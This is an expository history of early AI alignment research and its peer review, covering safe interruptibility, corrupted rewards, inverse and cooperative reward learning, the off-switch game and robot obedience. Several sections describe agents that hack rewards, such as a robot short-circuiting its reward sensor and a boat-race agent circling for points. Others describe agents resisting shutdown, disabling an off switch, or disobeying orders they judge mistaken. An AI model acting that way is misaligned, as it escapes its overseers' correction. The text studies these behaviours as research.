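Their last theorem is about an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. No real machine could run this agent. They showed that even this agent can be safely interruptible, in the weaker sense that its average shortfall goes to zero, and offered this result as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. The theorem addresses only part of that worry, because it assumes the designers have already built a working interruption into the agent.

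The idea had already appeared in a different form in 2015, when Armstrong proposed giving an agent compensatory rewards to cancel the effect of an interruption. Soares and colleagues used the proposal in a paper on corrigibility, meaning an agent's openness to correction. Both papers appeared at a workshop on AI and ethics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-wrote the corrigibility paper, wrote in *Interruptibility* (2017) that the new work was a subproblem of corrigibility "as seen from a machine learning paradigm". MIRI's *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) described it even more soberly, as work on "error-tolerant agent designs". UAI's reviews are private, so it isn't known what its reviewers thought of the motive. But they could check the theorems with ordinary tools from reinforcement learning, whether or not they believed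 that a machine might one day resist its operators.

### Several learners at once

A year later, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) extended the work on safe interruptibility in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They began by discussing newspaper reports that had described the UAI paper as Google's "big red button". The researchers considered this description misleading, because installing a kill switch is easy and the hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid it.

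Their example has two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Each car earns reward for getting to its destination quickly and loses some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes the wheel to brake, which slows both cars down. Bob never interferes. But when Bob's car is very close, Adam doesn't brake because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate despite the small penalty, and Adam can no longer slow down safely even when there is snow on the road.

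Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm would not solve this. Nobody interrupts Bob's car, so it has no interruptions to disregard, and it learns from Adam's braking as part of the traffic. The old definition also fails, because it compares an agent with the best possible policy. When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and most algorithms are not guaranteed to reach it.

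El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore defined a property, dynamic safe interruptibility, that constrains every learning step. It has two conditions. First, agents must still try every action in every situation infinitely often, even as θₜ rises to 1. Second, although interruptions may change which actions the agents take, they must not affect what an agent learns from a given action. Given the agents' current tables, the situation and the action, the probability of each possible new table must not depend on θₜ.

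Q-learning gives a system this property if each agent observes the actions of all the others, but it fails if each agent sees only its own. In a simple game that proves this failure, two agents each play 0 or 1 and get a point if they match. Interruptions force the first to play 0 and the second to play 1, and the second agent's Q-table already favours 1. When the first agent plays 0, it gets a point only if the second is not interrupted and tries 0 at random. The probability of this is (1 − θ)ε/2, where θ is the probability of interruption and ε is the share of moves that the agents make at random. As θ rises, the first agent learns that playing 0 almost never earns a point, even though both agents would get one if they both played 0.

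The remedy is to signal to every agent at each step whether any agent was interrupted, so that all of them can discard the interrupted steps. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that deleting interrupted experience can distort learning. For example, an agent that deletes every step leading to a certain room will wrongly learn that it can't reach the room. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that this distortion doesn't arise in their model, where an interruption depends on the situation and the action but not on what happens afterwards.

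The drawback is slow learning. In one of El Mhamdi and colleagues' schedules, the chance of ignoring an interruption is a constant divided by the m-th root of the number of visits to a situation, where m is the number of agents. With ten agents and a constant of 1, a situation would need ten billion visits before that chance fell to 10%. The schedule has to work even when an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step. The researchers expected that practical systems could go faster, but they did not test this.

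### Counting surprises

Both interruptibility papers take the reward function as given. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies how an agent could learn the reward function from a person across many tasks. The ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning matters little if the agent only has to copy what it saw in one task, but it is dangerous if the agent uses the wrong reward function in a new one.

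"Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning" splits the reward into two parts. The task reward is explicit, such as points for parallel parking. The other part is hidden, stays the same across tasks, and covers things like courtesy towards other drivers. A car that knows only the task reward might park perfectly while boxing in its neighbours. In each task the agent proposes a policy. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates the right behaviour. The agent's goal is to cause as few surprises as possible over its lifetime.

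If the agent may choose the tasks, it can find the hidden reward quickly. It designs a task in which the person can either stay in a given situation or move to a reference situation worth 0, and it sets a task reward for staying. If the person stays, the hidden reward and the task reward add up to at least 0, and if the person moves, they add up to at most 0. Adjusting the task reward and repeating the test halves the remaining range. One demonstration does this for all situations at once, so ten demonstrations narrow a range of width 2 to about 0.002. Only a constant added to every reward remains undetermined, and it doesn't affect behaviour in any task.

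Usually the world chooses the tasks, and they may come in the worst possible order. For this case Amin and colleagues borrowed the ellipsoid method from the theory of optimisation. The agent keeps a set of hidden rewards that the person might have, in the shape of an ellipsoid, or stretched ball, and acts as if the centre were correct. Each surprise rules out everything on one side of a cut through the centre. The agent then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half, which always has less volume than the old one. But the cuts never remove hidden rewards very close to the true one, so the volume can't shrink for ever and the surprises have to stop. Their number is at most

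2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε),

where d is the number of quantities that make up the hidden reward. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1 this gives about 1,065 surprises. The owner of a new robot might find that excessive, but the limit holds for any sequence of tasks, however long. Amin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid a number of surprises that grows in proportion to d log(1/ε). Their own limit grows roughly with the square of d, so there was room for a better algorithm.

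The paper extends an unpublished preprint that Amin and Singh posted in 2016. Its introduction mentions AI safety, citing Bostrom and others on the danger of a wrongly specified reward. Amin and colleagues wrote that this literature mostly discussed broad ethical concerns and research directions, and presented their theorems as a precise treatment of one of the problems.

### Evidence that fits opposite goals

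The limit on surprises depends on the assumption that the person demonstrates the best behaviour without error. Two other papers examined what happens when the evidence about the goal is unreliable.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, distinguished the true reward from the reward that the agent observes. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In another, which really happened, an agent trained on a boat-racing game kept circling in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. The paper described both examples with a corruption function, which turns the true reward in each situation into the observed one. In the shower, this function gives the maximum reward of 1 whatever the true reward is.

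Their first theorem is a No Free Lunch theorem, a type of result showing that no method does well without some assumption about the problem. It concerns regret, the amount by which an agent falls short of one that knows the true reward. Without any assumption about the corruption, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

Rewards run from 0 to 1, so the proof can pair any world with true reward R with another whose true reward is 1 − R, and choose a corruption function that makes the two look identical. An agent therefore acts the same way in both. Its rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at each step and to t after t steps, so it can't do well in both. Even if the robot suspects that the shower reading is false, it can't rule out that the false reading is the one for baking cakes.

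Everitt and colleagues did not find this result surprising, since an agent can learn nothing from observed rewards if they can be corrupted in any way. They used it to work out which assumptions would help. Assuming that only a few situations are corrupt is not enough. Even an agent that treats observed reward as evidence about the true reward can then suffer almost the maximum regret, because it observes a situation's reward only while in that situation.

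One solution lets the agent learn about a situation from elsewhere, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether showering is good. If at most q situations are corrupt, a majority vote among more than 2q viewpoints always gives the right answer. The other solution, quantilisation, picks at random among all situations whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of choosing the highest. If the world has many other ways to earn high reward, and at most 0.1% of situations are corrupt, this keeps the average regret per step below about 0.06 out of 1. IJCAI accepted a shorter version of the paper for a track on AI and autonomy. The long version adds a few simple experiments that illustrate the theorems.

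In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) found a similar mirror image in human behaviour. People make systematic mistakes, so a machine inferring their goals must also infer how they turn goals into actions. Mindermann and Armstrong called this mapping a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and produces a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The machine observes only π and has to recover both p and R.

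Suppose that a woman always chooses tea over coffee. She may like tea and choose what she likes. She may also hate tea and reliably choose what she hates. In general, for any planner p there is a reversed planner −p, which does with each reward what p would do with its opposite: −p(R) = p(−R). Give the reversed planner the reversed reward, and the two minus signs cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

The two explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, but a machine that acted on the second would serve her coffee for the rest of her life. Mindermann and Armstrong assumed that the machine can already predict the person's behaviour perfectly, so further observation can't help. Amin and colleagues could remove the ambiguity by varying the tasks only because they assumed that people are rational.

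When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A program needs only a few extra characters to put a minus sign in front of both parts of the pair, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original, and simplicity does not distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

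Some absurd explanations may even be simpler than the true one. Any program that produces a planner and a reward can also produce the policy, with one short extra instruction to apply the first to the second. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three trivial explanations come very close to this minimum:

- The person has no preferences at all, and the planner produces π whatever the reward.
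- The person gets a point for doing whatever π prescribes, and always takes the action with the most immediate reward.
- The person loses a point for doing whatever π prescribes, and always takes the action with the least immediate reward.

The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to include the size of every human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers tend to influence what people will pay, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person may answer differently when the questions come in another order. So even someone who knew the policy completely would need much more information to write down a reasonable planner and reward. Mindermann and Armstrong offered this part only as a conjecture. Their results also depend on the programming language, because a contrived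 language could give the true explanation a very short name.

They concluded that a machine needs what they called normative assumptions, about what people value or what counts as rational, which no observation can supply. People judge each other's goals fairly well every day, presumably because they share many such assumptions. The conclusion is a reason to doubt purely observational methods, but methods that build in a little knowledge of human psychology could still work.

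### What the reviewers asked for

NeurIPS posted three reviews each for *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). For each paper, one of the three reviewers wanted experiments or other empirical support.

Some requests were much stronger than others. A reviewer of the repeated-learning paper made the request in one sentence at the end of a short, favourable review. A reviewer of the interruptibility paper wanted at least a synthetic experiment to see how much better the exploration schedule could do in practice, since it covered the worst possible operator. The reviewer also pointed out that the theorems apply only to agents that keep a table, while most applications need neural networks or something similar.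 The harshest request came from a reviewer of the Occam paper, who objected that it made strong claims about human behaviour without having any human perform a task.

None of the three papers had experiments in its main text when NeurIPS published it, so their other merits could outweigh this weakness.

Reviewers also saw other merits in these papers. One called the repeated-learning paper a comprehensive theoretical treatment of a new way to think about inverse reinforcement learning. Another liked the Occam paper because its setting was general enough for the results to apply to many existing methods. Two of the three reviewers of the interruptibility paper described it as an extension of the framework Orseau and Armstrong had presented at UAI, and one of them said that the earlier paper had opened many avenues of research and that this was an important one. The earlier work gave later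 researchers a definition to generalise and gave reviewers a standard to compare the new work with. A paper that had to introduce the whole problem of machines resisting shutdown would have had a harder time getting accepted.

Reviewers also cared about examples, perhaps more than about experiments. Two praised the example of Adam and Bob's cars, though one wondered whether cars from different manufacturers would share information about interruptions. Two reviewers of the repeated-learning paper asked for a concrete example to help readers follow the algorithms, and one of them said this was not a request for experiments. The same reviewer found the examples in the introduction too broad and "a little too 'strong AI'", a term for machines with general, human-like intelligence. This mild complaint is the only sign in the nine reviews of discomfort with alignment's larger ambitions. The reviewer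 objected that the examples didn't help readers understand the algorithms, but still thought the work valuable. The parking example in the published paper may have been added in response.

Reviewers disagreed most over the Occam paper. The reviewer who wanted evidence from people also doubted that it would have much impact, because it offered few solutions to the problems it described. This reviewer argued that researchers already knew many rewards fit the same behaviour, and that their usual methods performed well enough. That is a reasonable defence of existing methods when a machine only has to imitate an expert, but it is weaker when the machine has to act on the person's goals in new situations, where a reversed reward would be disastrous. A second reviewer rated the paper excellent for quality, originality and significance, and asked for little more than corrected typos. Later work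 did build on the result. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates it in terms of information. A planner and a reward together contain strictly more information than the behaviour they produce, but anyone who knows the behaviour and the planner can deduce the reward.

The third reviewer thought the main insight new and important, but objected that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the first theorem, on regret, and cited the theorem by number. The reviewer also objected that the simplicity argument relied on a strong assumption, that the true explanation stays complex even for someone who knows the policy, and on a constant that seemed chosen to make the proof work. This reviewer evidently knew the alignment literature well, which was rare in the reviewing pool, and gave the most demanding technical review of the three.

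After the authors replied, this reviewer updated the review to say that their explanation of the complexity assumption was convincing and that the score would go up. The reviewer's view on novelty did not change, and the reviewer advised putting less emphasis on the regret theorem and more on the failure of simplicity. The reviewers of the other two papers mentioned no changes in score, though they could have made some without saying so.

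Replies and revisions also had effects that don't appear in the scores. Between a spring 2017 preprint of the interruptibility paper and the published version, El Mhamdi and colleagues gave their definition the full name that a reviewer had asked for. In the conclusion, they added that cars would need common norms of communication. They also argued that their definition should suit neural networks because it doesn't require learning to reach an optimum. In response to the request for experiments, they only added more discussion.

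Mindermann and Armstrong revised more heavily. In the published paper, they credit the regret theorem to Everitt and colleagues and present the failure of simplicity as the main result. They removed the constant the reviewer had found contrived, and their argument now starts from a short list of basic operations, such as reversing a planner, that any reasonable programming language should express briefly.

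## How were new models of human and robot cooperation received?

Between 2016 and 2018, researchers at Berkeley published five papers that treat alignment as cooperation between a person who knows what she wants and a robot that doesn't know what she wants. The papers mainly offered a new way to state the problem. Most of the theorems were short, and the experiments used grids and simulated kitchens. Reviewers criticized the mathematics and experiments in the first paper, but NeurIPS accepted it, and the conference chose a follow-up for a full talk a year later.

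Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student of Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, was first author on three of the papers. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, he said the work began early in the second year of his doctorate, when his adviser came back from a sabbatical and suggested a complete change of direction, to AI safety. They started by trying to write down what the problem was.

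### A game with one secret

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two flaws in a seemingly obvious way to align a robot, which is to have it infer a person's reward function through inverse reinforcement learning and act on it. One flaw is easy to fix. A robot that watches somebody who wants coffee in the morning, and adopts her reward function, will want coffee for itself. Its goal should instead be to get the person what she wants.

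The other flaw is that the method assumes the person behaves as if nobody were watching. Someone who just makes coffee efficiently in front of a silent robot teaches it badly. She would do better to show it where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long. The robot should also be able to ask what the buttons do.

They therefore described the situation as a game between a human and a robot:

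- At the start, chance picks a situation s and a value θ, which fixes the reward function. Both players know how likely each θ is, but only the human sees which one it is.
- At every step, both players see the current situation and choose an action, aᴴ for the human and aᴿ for the robot.
- Both earn the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and each sees what the other did. The two actions together determine how likely each next situation is.

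The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone telling them to.

Finding the best pair of policies for two players who know different things is usually very hard. The time it takes can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem, because each player has to allow for everything the other may have seen. In this game, however, θ is the only private information, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. The coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that covers every possible θ, such as "start with the tomatoes if you want soup and with the bread if you want a sandwich".

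This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem in which a single agent acts without seeing the whole situation. The number of hidden states is the number of situations times the number of possible values of θ. The first theorem is that for any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same expected reward. It follows that the robot can play perfectly if it knows the current situation and the current probability of each θ, without remembering the whole history.

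### When an expert is a bad teacher

A small example shows why the human should sometimes do worse on purpose. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose that θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly better. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot sees that she prefers staples but not by how little, so it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1, but the robot concludes that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the total rises by more than 4, to 51. Her best policy is to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55).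 An expert who ignores the robot would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the same idea in a simulated grid. The human steers for the first half of each run while the robot watches, then the robot steers alone. The reward depends on three or ten features, each of which makes the area around some point better or worse. The robot learns with a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes it is watching an expert. A simulated expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little besides where that spot is. A simulated teacher gives up some reward to visit other good areas and show them to the robot.

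The preprint reports the robot's regret, or shortfall in reward, for 500 randomly chosen reward functions.

| Who demonstrates | Regret with 3 features | Regret with 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 11.3 | 16.1 |
| Teacher | 0.2 | 4.3 |

With ten features, teaching reduced the error in the robot's estimate of the rewards only from 15.3 to 13.3, but it cut regret by almost three quarters. The robot evidently learned the part of the reward function that mattered for its route. But the teacher was a program that knew which algorithm the robot was running and chose its own route to suit it. The experiment shows how much good teaching could help, but it doesn't measure how much people would help, since few owners of a household robot could teach this way.

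### Four doubtful reviewers

NeurIPS posted four reviews of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and every reviewer had reservations. The first reviewer thought the work was novel and potentially useful, but was not convinced it would work in practice, because there was no experiment with real data. This reviewer also asked whether the office example depended on giving the human and the robot different abilities. The grid experiment suggests it doesn't, since both players move the same way there.

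The second reviewer had a "quite mixed" opinion. The reviewer liked the general framework and the insight that a person may do better by not demonstrating the best behaviour, but thought the proofs seemed a bit hand-wavy and the theoretical results "quite straightforward". The reviewer also wondered whether the expert did so badly in the grid only because the robot saw a single route.

The third reviewer did not find the theory "particularly deep" either, and thought the paper's value depended mainly on how realistic and important the new model was. The reviewer therefore wanted a motivating example much earlier than page 6, and more about the real situations the game represents.

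The fourth review was the harshest. The reviewer found the paper well written and the problem interesting, but called the paper's technical quality and novelty "doubtful". The reviewer thought the proof of the first theorem, on the coordinator, was either wrong or unclear, because one step seemed to contradict the paper's definition of what the coordinator can do. The reviewer did not think the proof about expert demonstrations was mathematically sound either.

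NeurIPS nevertheless accepted *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a poster. Without scores or an explanation from the area chair, it is hard to tell how close the paper came to rejection. The third reviewer's comment suggests a likely reason for accepting it. Easy theorems and a toy experiment matter less when a paper's value lies in its model, as long as reviewers think the model is new and describes something important. Three of the four reviewers liked something about the model, and the fourth found the problem interesting. None of them asked for a state-of-the-art result, which would have made little sense because the game was new and there were no earlier results to compare against.

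The published version addressed some of the smaller complaints. The third reviewer had warned that not every reader would know the story of King Midas, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explained it in a sentence. They also removed the term "Nash equilibrium", which comes from the study of players with opposing interests, from the introduction after the second reviewer objected to it, and defined "best response", which the same reviewer had said was undefined. They did not add a motivating example at the start, and the paperclip example still first appeared on the fifth of nine pages.

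### Larger games

The coordinator makes the game easier to solve, but solving it is still very difficult in practice because the coordinator has to choose among all possible rules for the human, and their number grows exponentially with the number of goals she might have. If she has three possible actions and six possible goals, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules. If the robot also has three possible actions, the coordinator has 2,187 options at every step.

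Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in their ICML paper, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Because the human knows everything, an algorithm can calculate her best action for each goal directly once the robot's plan is fixed. It then has to compare only the robot's three actions instead of trying all the rules. They proved that this method still finds the best pair of policies.

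The new method was tested on a cooking task in which the human wants one of several recipes. At each step, the human and the robot can each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. They earn 1 point if they make the right dish and 0 otherwise. With two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took about 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds, roughly 3,500 times faster. With four recipes, the old method used up the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in about 0.3 seconds.

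In larger games, the human also taught the robot in more interesting ways. Suppose a sandwich needs two units of bread and one of meat, and a tomato soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. In the best solution, a human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing at first. Preparing bread would bring her closer to a sandwich, but the soup also needs bread, so the robot might not be able to tell which dish she wants. When she waits, the robot infers that she wants a sandwich, because she would have started with tomatoes if she had wanted soup. With three ingredients, a pair using the best solution always made the right dish, while a pair using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time.

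The new method also works if the human makes mistakes, provided that the robot has a model of how her choices depend on their value. But it works much better when she is willing to teach. In games with four recipes, the human and robot succeeded more than 90% of the time when she taught, even if she sometimes chose badly. When she behaved like an ordinary expert, they succeeded about 70% of the time, or about 40% if she also made mistakes. Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot study to see whether people teach this way, and described the results as encouraging but very preliminary.

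### Would a robot let itself be switched off?

IJCAI accepted *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) for its main track. The paper turns an argument of Russell's into a one-round game. Russell argued that almost any goal gives a robot a reason to stay on, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. He was replying to some researchers who had argued in the mid-2010s that a machine would have no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programmed it to protect itself.

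The robot is considering an action but isn't sure whether the human would like the result. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot gives the action a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and she knows which value is correct.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
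|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the human stops the robot only when the action would hurt her, and a robot that wants what she wants would then prefer to be stopped. The main theorem generalizes this result. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

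A robot that is certain of an action's value gains nothing by asking the human, and it will bypass her if it also thinks she might choose wrongly. A robot also gains nothing from an off switch that goes off at random, because the event carries no information about the action. Earlier work on corrigibility by Soares and colleagues had at best made an agent indifferent to its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot a positive reason to keep the switch by making it unsure of its goal and having it treat the human's decision as evidence.

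Human error weakens this reason to defer. In the example above, suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, which is more than the 2 points for acting at once only if e is below 0.4. If the robot were 90% sure the action was good, acting would be worth 8 and waiting 9 − 10e, so waiting would be better only if e were below 0.1. In this example, the robot defers only if the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be wrong itself.

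*The Off-Switch Game* uses a slightly more forgiving model, in which people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. The robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Waiting is then better when

σ² E[π′] > |μ| Pr(C).

Here Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ measures how much more likely she is to let the robot act when the action is slightly more valuable. The left side is large if the robot is uncertain and her decisions reflect what is good for her. The right side is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

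Making a robot extremely uncertain about what people want would lead it to always ask, but a robot that knows nothing about their wishes can't pick a sensible action to propose. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to defer but less useful, and that its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. They also noted an important limitation, which is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in this game. If the robot could learn about her wishes in another way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, find out what she wanted and then decide for itself.

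IJCAI accepted "The Off-Switch Game" even though the paper is entirely about a machine that might resist shutdown. It opens with the risks of misbehaving AI and quotes Alan Turing on turning off the power to a machine that thinks better than people do. Its game has one round, and it includes no experiments with people or learning algorithms. Reviewers could not set aside its concern with AI risk by treating it as ordinary reinforcement learning, as they could with the work on safe interruptibility.

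### Obedience over many rounds

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a second IJCAI paper that year, extended the question to a long series of orders. In each round, the human orders the robot to take an action. The robot can obey, or it can use all her orders so far to estimate what she wants and do what seems best.

Always obeying is a robot's best policy only if the person giving the orders never makes a mistake. If she sometimes does, a robot that estimates her preferences correctly will do better on average, and will eventually follow only her good orders. The gain is largest with the people who make the most mistakes, though the robot also takes longer to learn from them.

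This apparent argument for disobedient robots assumes that the robot's model of people is right. Milli and colleagues simulated robots that considered too few or too many features when modeling what people care about. A robot with too many was more obedient than it should have been, but still ended up doing as well as possible because it learned to ignore the irrelevant ones. A robot missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that followed every order. For example, a robot that doesn't know people care about noise will see an order to vacuum later as a mistake.

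They also suggested a way to check whether a robot is missing something. With one common way of estimating preferences, a robot that has heard only one order should nearly always agree with it. If the robot's estimate often contradicts the order it is based on, the robot is probably missing something and should keep obeying. In the simulations, a robot that obeyed its first ten orders while running this check did better than before when it was missing features, and equally well when it wasn't. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should err on the side of obedience for now, even if they should eventually decide for themselves.

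### A written reward function as evidence

The game can also describe a designer who writes a reward function and gives it to a robot. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argued that the robot should treat the function as evidence of what the designer wanted, taking into account the conditions under which she wrote it, rather than follow it literally.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer called Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where it can. She tests it on dirt paths and lawns and writes a reward function that works well there. Then the robot goes somewhere with lava, which Alice never considered. Her function gives lava an arbitrary value, so the robot may drive through it.

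The method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Let w* be the weights that Alice really puts on features such as grass, dirt and lava, and w̃ the weights that she wrote down. A robot that follows w̃ in the training environment will encounter certain amounts of each feature, and φ̃ is the list of these amounts on average. The value of this behaviour to Alice is w*·φ̃, the sum of each amount times its true weight. The probability that she would write w̃ is then

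P(w̃ | w*) = exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*),

where β says how good she is at designing rewards, and Z(w*) adds up the same exponential for every function that she could have written. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, turns this around:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*).

There was no lava in training, so the amount of lava in φ̃ is zero whatever reward function she wrote. The formula always multiplies lava's true weight by zero, so that weight doesn't affect the result. The robot therefore learns a good deal about grass and dirt from her reward function but nothing about lava.

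The robot still has to choose a route despite this uncertainty. Suppose it considers −10, 0 and +10 equally likely values for lava. The average is 0, so a robot that maximised its average reward would take a short cut across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the robot more cautious. It samples plausible reward functions and, at each step of a possible route, counts only the lowest reward that any of them gives. Lava then counts as −10, so the robot goes around it.

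In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about existential risk from AI, Hadfield-Menell said that his first attempt at cautious planning had failed totally and that it took him a long time to find out why. A constant added to every reward can't be inferred from the evidence, but it affects which reward function looks worst, and these constants obscured the real differences between the functions. The solution was to choose a reference point at which all the functions must agree. This choice also determines what the robot does when it doesn't know what to do. If the reference is its starting position, the robot tends to stay put. In a comparison, the average behaviour from training worked best as the reference, which made the robot look for familiar trade-offs.

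In the main test, the training grid was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the new grid contained 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often the robot drove onto lava. When it had a separate indicator for each type of ground, the cautious robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that took the written reward literally. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the new grid, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The literal robot could mistake lava for the target, while the cautious one went to the target on which both sensors agreed.

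In a harder version, the robot had no indicator for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava well if Alice had based her reward on these raw numbers, but did much worse if she had first trained a program to sort squares into dirt, grass or target, because the program could mistake lava for the target. The method also needs the reward function to be a weighted sum, and it has to solve a planning problem for every function it considers, which would be slow in a complicated world. A cautious robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

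### A warmer reception

The reviewers of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) were much more positive than those of the first paper. One recommended acceptance, calling the formulation "quite elegant" and the paper novel and thought-provoking. This reviewer mainly wanted better experiments. The toy grids were suitable as a proof of concept, but the reviewer would have liked a real-world problem in which a person provided the reward. Another reviewer found the problem interesting and relevant to the real world, but was confused by a picture of a robot exploiting a badly designed reward.

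The remaining reviewer found the idea very interesting but the mathematics very confused. Much of the confusion concerned Z(w*). The reviewer expected it to be the usual constant in Bayes' rule, which adds up the probabilities of all possible explanations, here the rewards Alice may have intended. Instead, it summed over the rewards she might have written. The paper's constant was correct, because the formula for P(w̃ | w*) needs its own constant, which can't be ignored since it changes with w*, but the notation made this hard to see. The reviewer thought the experiments were probably right but said the paper as written made this impossible to judge. After the authors replied, the reviewer understood the section much better and changed the score accordingly.

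A later version of the paper is also clearer. It gives the constant in full, as the reviewer had asked, and omits the picture that had confused two of the reviewers.

NeurIPS scheduled *Inverse Reward Design* as a full talk, as it did for about 6% of accepted papers that year. The experiments were small and simulated, like those in the 2016 paper. *Inverse Reward Design* may have done better because its problem was easier to grasp. Most people who have trained a reinforcement learning agent have written a reward function that went wrong, while few people in 2016 had thought about teaching a robot in a two-player game. *Inverse Reward Design* also had an algorithm that visibly fixed a failure, and it could cite the earlier game as published work. But different people reviewed the two papers, and there were only seven reviews in all, so luck could explain much of the difference.

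### What the authors left out

None of the seven reviewers objected to the idea that badly aligned AI could be dangerous. The 2016 paper mentioned this danger only briefly, citing Bostrom on the long-term implications for humanity before turning to self-driving cars and personal assistants. Hadfield-Menell later suggested on AXRP that this restraint was necessary. He said the paper was partly motivated by the limits on how much people can tell an advanced system about their goals, since nobody can imagine every situation it might meet, but that this was "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015".

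If he was right, peer review shaped the paper before any reviewer had seen it, and the published reviews could not show this. He was recalling, several years later, what he had expected reviewers to do. The off-switch paper suggests that he could be more open by 2017, at least at IJCAI. He said that safety had become less of a taboo among AI researchers over those years, arguably in part because of papers like that one.

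The off-switch paper was partly an answer to a claim Russell had kept hearing in debates, that people could simply turn a dangerous machine off. Asked whether it had changed its critics' minds, Hadfield-Menell said "Not really". He thought the argument was sound but that the critics had moved on to other concerns. He believed some of them had mainly worried that talk of catastrophe would hurt research funding. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote a long blog post in reply, which Hadfield-Menell recommended to listeners who wanted the other side.

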